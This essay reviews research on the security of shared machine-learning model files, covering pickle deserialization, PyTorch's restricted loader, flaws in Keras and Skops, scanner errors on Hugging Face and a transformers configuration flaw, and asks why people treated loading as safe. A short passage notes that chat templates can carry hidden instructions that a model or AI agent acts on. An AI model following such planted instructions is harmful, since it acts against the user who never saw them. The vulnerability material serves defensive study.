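| Period | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Repositories with a pickle file (Kellas and colleagues) | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | 44.9% |
| 2025 | Models that use safetensors (Laufer and colleagues) | Models released with weights, from a dataset of 1.86 million | 6.6% |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Repositories with a file that requires pickle (Qin and colleagues) | 10,023 repositories created in that year, with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | 9.3% |

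The drop from 44.9% to 9.3% suggests that most authors of new, popular models now choose something other than pickle. It doesn't show that pickle almost disappeared within a year, because the later study left out all the older repositories.

Downloads give a better idea of what people actually use. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on differences between programs that read pickle, monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. But Kellas and colleagues, who made the measurement, found that 1.7 billion of those 2.1 billion downloads came from repositories that also had a safetensors file:

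1.7 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 81%.

Hugging Face's `from_pretrained` loads the safetensors file when a repository has both safetensors and pickle files, so many of these users probably never opened the pickle file. The other 400 million or so downloads a month came from repositories that had pickle files but no safetensors files. Those repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

In April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees PyTorch, adopted Safetensors as one of its own projects, as Mitchell reported in *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models* (2026).

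### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's developers kept the pickle format but limited what a file can do. With `weights_only=True`, the loader still follows the file's instructions, but before importing a function it checks the name against a short list of approved functions. If the name isn't on the list, loading stops with an error. Authors don't have to convert files that need only approved functions.

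The option first appeared in version 1.13, in late 2022, and became the default in version 2.6. PyTorch released version 2.6 on January 29, 2025, although Kellas and colleagues date it to November 2024. Before version 2.6, `torch.load` used unrestricted pickle unless a program turned the option on. After upgrading, a program that didn't set the option could fail to load a checkpoint it had opened for years. For example, a researcher might have saved the model's best accuracy next to the weights as a number from NumPy, a common Python library for arrays. Rebuilding that number can require a NumPy function that isn't on PyTorch's list.

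To see how often this would happen, Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories whose models were available only as pickle files. Without running the files, they listed the functions each one called and compared them with PyTorch's list of allowed functions. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that wasn't on the list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

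Users can approve extra functions one at a time, but they have to decide for themselves which are safe. Setting `weights_only=False` is quicker and removes the restriction for the whole file. Some libraries do this for their users. The language library flair, for example, turns off the restriction in its own loading function because its models need functions outside the list. One flair model, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times.

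A flaw made public in April 2025 let a specially made file run code despite the `weights_only=True` restriction. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* gives the flaw's official severity score as 9.8 out of 10. PyTorch 2.6 had already fixed it, so only people on older versions were still exposed, including anyone who had put off upgrading to keep old checkpoints working.

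### PickleBall's separate rules for each library

PyTorch uses one allowlist for everybody, which is too short for flair and probably longer than many simple models need. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to find which kinds of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user loads a flair model, PickleBall allows what flair's models should need and blocks the rest.

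The team tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research. It loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and stopped all the malicious ones, while adding about 2.6% to the loading time. PyTorch's restricted loader opened 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall.

The 252 test models seem to have been harder to load than usual, so PickleBall's 79.8% success rate is not an estimate for the whole hub. PyTorch's loader could handle everything in about 85% of the repositories in the survey but did much worse on these models. According to Qin and colleagues, 36 of PickleBall's 51 failures were YOLO models, a popular family for finding objects in images. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still try to do harm by combining functions that a library's models legitimately use.

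### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras and Skops are designed to make it safe to share a complete model, which is harder than sharing only its weights. Skops is a Hugging Face library from 2022 for saving models made with scikit-learn, a package for simpler kinds of machine learning. Keras and Skops both describe the model in JSON. Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, that blocks embedded Python code. Skops shows users a list of unfamiliar types and loads the file only if they approve.

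In 2025 Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in these protections, three in each library. All six let a model file run code of the attacker's choice.

The team also found a way around the fix for the Keras flaw in which the loader called Python functions named in the JSON. A model could use Keras's own internal functions to turn safe mode off. Keras also silently ignored the safe-mode setting when it opened a file in its older HDF5 format.

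Two of the Skops flaws arose because Skops checked one name in the file and then used another, so a user could review the list and approve something harmless while something else ran. The third was in a feature for writing model cards. If a file wasn't in the Skops format, this feature switched to a pickle-based loader without asking the user.

The developers of both libraries have fixed all six flaws. Still, the two approval flaws are a serious problem for the idea behind Skops, which leaves the final decision to users. Even a security expert couldn't have made a good decision from the information on the screen.

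### What Hugging Face's scanners catch

Hugging Face scans every upload with the general antivirus program ClamAV; PickleScan, which lists the functions named in a pickle file; and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. In October 2025, Siddiq and colleagues checked four other hubs and found no documented automatic scanning on any of them. Scanning puts the least burden on authors, who can keep uploading any format.

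With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that used their six flaws, along with some ordinary Keras models for comparison. By then the flaws had been public for several weeks. The site shows each file's most severe result as its final label:

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, function named in the JSON | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
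| Keras, safe mode turned off from inside | Suspicious | Never finished | None |
| Keras, older HDF5 format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, first mismatch | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, second mismatch | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file for the Skops model-card flaw | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The two Skops files ran code when loaded, but Hugging Face labeled them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format, when "Not scanned" would have been accurate. The mistake is awkward because Hugging Face created Skops and recommends it as a secure way to share models.

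The last row shows the opposite error, a false alarm. Keras's Lambda layers can hold Python code, but the one in this file did nothing, and JFrog's report still described it as malicious. PickleScan and ClamAV found nothing in any of the files. PickleScan used filenames to decide which files to examine, so it skipped even the pickle file that the other two scanners caught.

Qin and colleagues found many more false alarms among ordinary models. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 pickle files in the researchers' sample of popular repositories, with 5,840 labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. They then ran PickleScan on those files and another 685 that had no valid scan result, and it wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 (25.1%). These files weren't a random sample of the hub, so the rate across the whole hub may differ.

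Suppose 129 files in every million are malicious, the rate that Zhao and colleagues found for models in 2024, and a scanner catches them all but also flags 25.1% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged file is really malicious is then

129 ÷ (129 + 250,968) ≈ 0.05%,

or about 1 in 1,950. A person who ignores such a warning will nearly always be right, which makes the warning almost useless. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, looks at how a file uses each function as well as at its name, and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless files in their tests. At that rate, about 1 flagged file in 55 would be malicious. That is still a lot of false alarms, but a security team could investigate them all.

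A correct warning may not stop people either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a model that was referenced in 594 places across 449 code repositories, although scanners had flagged it for running code through pickle. These references don't prove that anyone loaded the model, but the warning clearly hadn't ended its use.

### A configuration file that ran code

In June 2026, Pluto Security described a flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library that let a model's configuration run a stranger's Python code even with `trust_remote_code` off. A perfect scanner for weights would have missed it, and storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented it, because the attack didn't use the weights.

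The flaw entered the library in version 4.56.0, on August 29, 2025. Pluto reported it on February 23, 2026, through a bug-reporting service that mistakenly closed the report as a duplicate, so Pluto also contacted Hugging Face directly. Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, nine days after the first report. The library now ignores the two internal settings an attacker could have misused. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for add-on programs of this kind that come from outside an official Hugging Face collection.

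The public learned about the flaw much later. The release notes for the fixed version listed a "security vulnerability" among routine repairs but didn't say how serious it was. The official vulnerability record appeared on May 24, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) dates Pluto's announcement to June 4. For 81 days, a fix was available but most users had no good reason to install it quickly. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

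The number of people at risk is less clear. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the US government's record, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto, which traced the code, says only versions from 4.56.0 onward were vulnerable, and only if the user had also installed the optional `kernels` package. Pluto counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels` in the same period. The smaller number is probably a better guide, though Pluto notes that the package is common on the GPU servers attackers would most like to reach. Pluto demonstrated the attack but did not report that anyone had used it.

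OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), published on June 3, describes another flaw in transformers that let a model's configuration override the user's choice not to run remote code. The flaw was in the loading code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images.

### Code and templates around the weights

Weights do nothing until other software reads the settings, builds the model and prepares its input. A data-only weights file makes it safe to load the weights, but doesn't make those other steps safe. PyTorch's restricted loader has the same limit, since its users still need the architecture code.

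Chat templates are easy to overlook, but whoever writes one can add instructions that the model reads and the user never sees. Siddiq and colleagues mention prompt templates as a place where an attacker might insert these instructions. Such an attack can work even if the weights are plain data and loading them is harmless, because it depends on a person or an AI agent acting on the text afterward.

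### Does strict loading break published work?

Maintainers who turn off these protections usually do it so that existing models keep working. Kellas and colleagues attribute decisions like flair's to convenience and to pressure from users who want their models to load. Researchers also want old checkpoints to keep loading so that they can check published results.

The maintainers are right that strict loading has a drawback. It would block at least one model in 15.4% of the repositories that Kellas and colleagues surveyed, and many owners have ignored even conversions already made for them. If a researcher who published a model in 2019 has left the field, the old pickle file may be the only copy of the weights.

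But this is a better reason to make exceptions than to turn the restriction off. Nearly 85% of the surveyed repositories would have loaded without trouble. A library that disables the restriction for all its models also disables it for any malicious file disguised as one of them. Its developers could instead approve the specific functions their models need. They know the code and would have to do this only once, whereas each user who now gets a warning has to investigate it themselves. If a file still doesn't load, a careful user can open it on an isolated machine with no passwords or network connection and save the weights as safetensors.

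Keras and Skops show that developers can make loading safer without dropping support for old files. When Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras ignored safe mode for files in the older HDF5 format, Google's security team declined to treat this as a flaw that needed fixing and said users shouldn't rely on safe mode for that level of protection. Keras's developers fixed it anyway by applying the restrictions to HDF5 files too. The Skops developers kept their pickle-based fallback but required users to turn it on with a setting called `allow_pickle`. Either change can break existing programs, but the user gets an error message and can then decide whether to trust the file.

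Google's team also told the researchers that a truly safe mode isn't possible in Python, because "models are code". The claim is fair for formats that can rebuild almost any Python object, and the repeated flaws in Keras support it, but it doesn't hold for all checkpoints. The weights of most models are only arrays of numbers, which a program can read without running any code the model's author wrote.

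## Did open-science habits lead people to treat loading as safe?

Open-science habits probably led people to load many more checkpoints, but there is little direct evidence that they made people believe loading was safe. Many developers knew that a model could run code, while others didn't know or realized the danger only from the name of a setting. Programmers outside research also run strangers' code without reading it, so scientific norms can't be the whole explanation.

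### What 53 model users worried about

The most direct evidence about people's beliefs comes from a survey by Digregorio and colleagues. They recruited participants through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies, without mentioning that the study was about security. 62 people completed the survey, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared a model. Their main fields were machine learning or AI (33 people), cybersecurity (9) and related areas such as data science (11).

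Participants looked at four short Python scripts that loaded a shared model. They rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort. They could write their own reasons or choose from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and cybersecurity risks.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Participants who raised code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
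| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

A model file can run code under either of the `False` settings. Yet at least

44 − 28 = 16

participants raised this danger for Keras and not for PyTorch. They evidently knew that loading a model could run code, but didn't apply that knowledge to the PyTorch script. The names of the settings may explain the difference, since `safe_mode=False` sounds like a warning and `weights_only=False` does not. This is an inference, because the scripts also used different frameworks.

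Participants were much more comfortable with Keras once safe mode was on. That was partly reasonable, because safe mode blocks some attacks, but the same researchers had found three ways around Keras's protections. With safe mode on, only 4 of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity still raised the risk of code execution, compared with 4 of the 9 who worked in the field.

The restricted PyTorch script came with a note that users would have to supply the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code. Some of the 13 people who still worried may have been thinking of that code, which would have been a valid concern.

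Finally, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans its files. They may have trusted the scanners or the site's reputation, and their answers don't show which.

The 53 participants were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would give the 53% figure for unrestricted PyTorch a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Cybersecurity specialists made up 17% of the participants, probably more than their share of all model users, so the sample may be unusually cautious. The list of possible reasons may also have reminded people of a risk they would not have thought of themselves.

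The opposite error is also possible, because someone who understood the risk and didn't mind it could have given a high comfort score and listed no concerns. The 25 people who did not mention code execution for the unrestricted PyTorch script may therefore have known it was possible.

### Developers who wrote about trust and safetensors

Siddiq and colleagues studied what developers wrote unprompted by searching GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch forums for `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`. They kept 612 relevant items. Of these, 519 (85%) were GitHub issues and pull requests, so most of the writers were trying to fix or change software.

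Many wrote about practical problems, such as a model that would not load, a library that did not pass the setting on, or a cloud service that refused to run remote code. Some developers wanted a model's code moved into the official library so they would no longer need the setting.

Others misunderstood the setting. Siddiq and colleagues report that many users thought it only permitted loading metadata, when it allows the repository's Python code to run. Some also believed that choosing a particular revision of a model automatically turned the setting on.

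But other developers understood the danger well. They worried about malicious code and cited their organizations' security policies. Some copied a repository and edited the model's files by hand, or changed the library itself, to avoid turning the setting on.

These discussions show that all these views exist, but not how common they are. The search could find only people who had come across one of the two settings, so it would miss someone who opened a pickle file without considering the risk. The two researchers who decided which items were relevant agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.50 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A senior colleague resolved their disagreements.

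Casey and colleagues did a similar study of safetensors, using 418 Stack Overflow posts, GitHub pull requests and Hugging Face discussions. Many developers asked how to load the files or fix an error. Some compared the format with pickle and mentioned security, and one expected the industry to move to safetensors for security reasons.

The researchers also read the comments on pull requests from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Only 27 of the pull requests had comments from at least two people, and a key concern was whether the converted model still worked. When one developer questioned the point of safetensors, Hugging Face staff explained what an attacker could do with a pickle file. Another developer wrote that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that safetensors files loaded much faster.

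Casey and colleagues conclude from a few comments that outside developers seem less worried about pickle than Hugging Face's staff are. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. Casey and colleagues also interpret the growing use of safetensors as a sign that developers are aware of security problems, or at least willing to address them. This evidence is weak too, because developers who cared only about speed would have made the same switch.

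### The case for open science as the cause

The strongest argument for blaming open science starts from a duty to share. PyTorch opened its 2019 announcement of PyTorch Hub by calling reproducibility "an essential requirement for many fields of research". In the same year, Meta AI described scientists who argued that AI researchers must release more details so that others could confirm their results. If authors have a duty to publish a model, their colleagues need to load it to check the work, and a researcher who refused to open a stranger's checkpoint would look unhelpful rather than careful.

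Official examples then made loading a routine step. PyTorch's developers promised users "a single command" and did not warn them that this command would run the repository owner's code.

The checks researchers heard about were also for quality. VentureBeat's *Facebook launches PyTorch Hub for reproducing AI model results* quotes the PyTorch team's goal of collecting "high-quality, easily reproducible, maximally beneficial models". Conference checklists likewise covered results, not whether a file was safe to open. A researcher could easily have assumed that a model on an official list had passed every check that mattered.

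This account is plausible, and the documents support each step. But they only show what institutions asked researchers to do, so they can't establish what researchers concluded about the files. The survey had no question about open science, and neither study of online discussions was designed to test its influence.

Researchers could test this idea by showing all participants the same loading script, then telling half that the checkpoint came with a published paper and half that it came with a company's product. If open-science norms make people less careful, the first group should worry less about loading it.

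Some evidence suggests that open-science habits sometimes made people more careful about running code. Siddiq and colleagues found that leaderboards, which rank models by their test results, sometimes forbid `trust_remote_code` for reasons that include fairness, reproducibility and the need to run models in isolation. In its 2018 announcement of TensorFlow Hub, Google both promoted sharing and warned about runnable code.

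Open science could also have increased the danger without changing anyone's beliefs. If researchers load twice as many checkpoints, and each is as likely to be malicious as before, they should expect about twice as many attacks, even if they all understand the risk. The evidence for this effect is much better, since researchers had strong practical reasons to load one another's weights.

### What the explanations predict

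Four other explanations could account for the same behavior. Several of them could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Open-science norms | Researchers worry less than similar programmers outside research, especially about files that come with papers |
| Ordinary software reuse | Programmers with no scientific duty to share also run strangers' code without checking it |
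| Library defaults | People's caution changes with the settings and warnings they see, even if scientific norms stay the same |
| A habit from Caffe | People who began with data-only files stay relaxed after switching to pickle, and pass the habit on |
| Few known attacks | People who understand the risk load files anyway, and become more careful after a publicized attack |

Nobody seems to have tested the prediction about researchers. Digregorio and colleagues recruited people from universities and companies, but their paper compares participants by field, not by workplace.

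### Programmers outside research

JavaScript programmers run strangers' code all the time, usually for reasons unrelated to science. They download packages from the main JavaScript registry with the command `npm install`. If a package has installation scripts, npm runs them automatically with the user's full privileges, before the programmer has used any of the package's functions (*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, 2026).

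Only 2.2% of packages have such scripts, but an average package relies on 79 others. If the scripts were spread evenly, those 79 packages would include

79 × 0.022 ≈ 1.7

with an installation script. The programmer may never have heard of either the package or its author.

Python programmers face a similar danger when they install packages from PyPI. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) examined 846 malicious packages and found that 580 (68.6%) attacked during installation. Another 161 attacked when a program imported the package. Like a malicious pickle file, these packages do their harm before the user has tried out what they downloaded.

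A tool's design affects when an attack can happen. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of attacks on several registries, found that 56% of malicious packages started their harmful code during installation. None of the malicious Ruby packages did, because Ruby had no comparable installation step. Ruby programmers avoided that kind of attack without having to be more careful, just as Caffe's users avoided the dangers of pickle.

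Programmers rarely guard against these risks by reading the code. In a survey of Rust programmers, *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) found that only 24% always or often reviewed changes to the packages they depended on, and only 29% always or often looked at who had made the changes. Many said that reviewing everything was hard. Developers also relied on contributors' reputations, much as Hugging Face users do.

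The evidence fits the prediction about ordinary software reuse well. Jones and colleagues note that model hubs copied the general design of package registries and that engineers reuse models in much the same way as packages. An engineer who had installed Python packages for years could have brought the same habits to Hugging Face without thinking about reproducibility.

However, programmers know that a package contains code. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) reports that npm developers value security highly and recognize that their own packages fall short. The comparison with npm therefore explains why people run code they haven't read, but not why some people think a checkpoint contains no code.

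The comparison with package registries shows that the behavior doesn't depend on a specifically scientific duty to share. It doesn't rule out the influence of sharing norms in general, because open-source programmers have also long encouraged one another to publish and reuse code.

Package users also have better tools. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* points out that npm and PyPI users can run programs that check their dependencies for known security problems, and record the hash of each package so that a changed file won't install. Similar tools for models either don't exist or are at an early stage, so an equally careful programmer gets less help with models than with packages.

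### Defaults and names

Until PyTorch 2.6, the line `torch.load("model.pth")` unpickled files without restrictions, though nothing in it suggests danger. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers' notice about the new default, calls the old behavior "inherently unsafe". In the survey, 53% of participants raised code execution, but they had seen the words `weights_only=False`, so fewer people may notice the danger in ordinary code.

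PyTorch began to warn users about the coming change in version 2.4. In *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False"*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of the speech-recognition model Whisper was worried because every time they installed the software, they saw PyTorch's warning that a malicious pickle file could run arbitrary code. This is only one person, but the defaults explanation predicts that users will become concerned when they are warned of the danger.

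*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* analyzed public code that used models flagged as unsafe by Protect AI, covering 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. In 533 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger a deserialization problem. In 272 of these (51%), the programmer had used a function that the paper classed as having no safeguard against it. In the other 261, the programmer had left out or turned off an available safeguard.

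The second number is probably too high as a count of unsafe choices. Newer versions of PyTorch apply the restriction by default when code leaves out `weights_only`, and a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. But none of the recurring patterns in the code checked the file's hash or origin, so programmers mostly relied on whatever the library did for them.

The adoption of safetensors also suggests that convenience mattered a great deal. Casey and colleagues found 418 commits that added safetensors files to older repositories. In 95.7% of them, the owner accepted a file that Hugging Face's conversion tool had already made.

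Defaults are probably the best-supported explanation for how people behaved, but some of their effect may have come indirectly from open science. PyTorch's developers promoted one-line loading as a way to reproduce research, and strict loading was harder to introduce partly because researchers wanted old checkpoints to keep working.

That indirect effect was probably limited. Python programmers were using pickle long before machine learning conferences had reproducibility checklists, and developers built one-line installation into npm for convenience. PyTorch would probably have had an easy but unsafe loading function even if nobody had cared about reproducibility.

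### A habit from Caffe?

Early Caffe users had good reason to think of a checkpoint as data, because Caffe's file format had no instruction for running the author's code. When they moved to frameworks that used pickle, which can run code when a file is loaded, they could easily have kept thinking of checkpoints this way if nobody pointed out the difference.

Open-science habits would help explain the false belief that checkpoints contain only numbers, which the comparison with npm does not explain. They also fit the way researchers still call a file "the weights" even when it is a pickle program that rebuilds the weights.

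But there is very little evidence for it. The survey results don't show whether people who started with Caffe were less worried than people who started later. Lasagne and other projects were sharing pickle files while Caffe was still popular, so there was only a short period when most researchers could have used nothing but data-only files. Many of today's users must have started long after Caffe was popular and could have picked up the habit only from tutorials, older code or colleagues.

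The survey's PyTorch results are also inconclusive. Fewer people worried about code execution when the script loaded only weights. They may have thought of weights as harmless, but the restricted loader really is safer, so well-informed people should have worried less too.

### Few known attacks

Most people who load checkpoints have never had a bad experience, because known malicious models are rare. A researcher who loads a hundred files without trouble has some reason to expect the next one to be fine. This experience can leave a false belief that loading is safe uncorrected, but it also gives people who understand the risk a sensible reason to take it.

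The evidence that publicized attacks made people more careful is weak. When PyTorch's developers announced the new default, they cited a recent attack on large clusters by an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. But PyTorch had been warning about the change since version 2.4, so the attack doesn't explain why the developers planned it.

In another possible example, Casey and colleagues found that repositories in their sample accepted 131 conversions to safetensors on March 27, 2024, five weeks after HiddenLayer had shown how to hijack the conversion tool. The researchers suggest that Hugging Face may have released a safer version of the tool around then, but they found no firm evidence for this.

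Even if malicious models had been common ten years ago, many users might still have loaded files without looking at them. Researchers have collected hundreds of malicious PyPI packages, and people still install packages with one command. The main response to malicious packages has been better tools, such as scanners and automatic security alerts. Model hubs would probably have introduced similar tools sooner if attacks had been more common.

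### Believing a file is safe and accepting the risk

It is usually impossible to tell from the code that loads a checkpoint whether the person running it knew the risk. One person may think the checkpoint contains only numbers, while another knows that it could run a program but thinks an attack is unlikely and wants to finish an experiment.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reports that 3,757 flagged models were mentioned in 5,040 GitHub repositories. It suggests that developers may have put performance or ease of use ahead of security, or may not have known enough about the risks, and it recommends surveys to find out. Developers may also never have seen the warnings, which appear on a model's web page but not in the program that downloads it.

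Some of the code looks as if programmers knowingly accepted the risk. In 48 places, a programmer had set `trust_remote_code=True` when loading a flagged model. Another programmer had downloaded a checkpoint and loaded it with `weights_only=False`. Programmers don't add these settings by accident, but they could have copied them from a readme or an answer to an error message. Some developers also think the trust setting only covers metadata, so a programmer who set it may not have understood what it permitted.

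At least 16 participants in the survey seem to fit neither description, because they knew that a model could run code but didn't mention it for the unrestricted PyTorch script. They may have known about the danger in general but failed to notice it in that case. A clearer name or a warning could help them more than a lesson on pickle.

A simple model shows how the explanations could work together. Let *B* be the benefit a person gets from loading a checkpoint, *p* the chance that they think it is malicious, *L* the loss an attack would cause, and *c* the effort of loading it. The person will load the file if

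*B* > *p* × *L* + *c*.

Open science gives researchers more reason to load a shared model, because they need it to check or extend published work. Library defaults reduce the effort of loading it. The rarity of attacks gives people good reason to think one is unlikely, but a misleading name or a habit from Caffe could lead them to ignore the risk entirely without thinking about it.

The popularity of shared checkpoints is weak evidence of how many people believed they were safe, because people who knew the risk could still have good reason to load them. A researcher who values a model at $500 of saved work, and who would lose $10,000 in an attack, should still load it at a 1-in-1,000 risk if loading takes almost no effort, since the expected loss is only $10. Someone who wrongly thinks the risk is zero will make the same choice.
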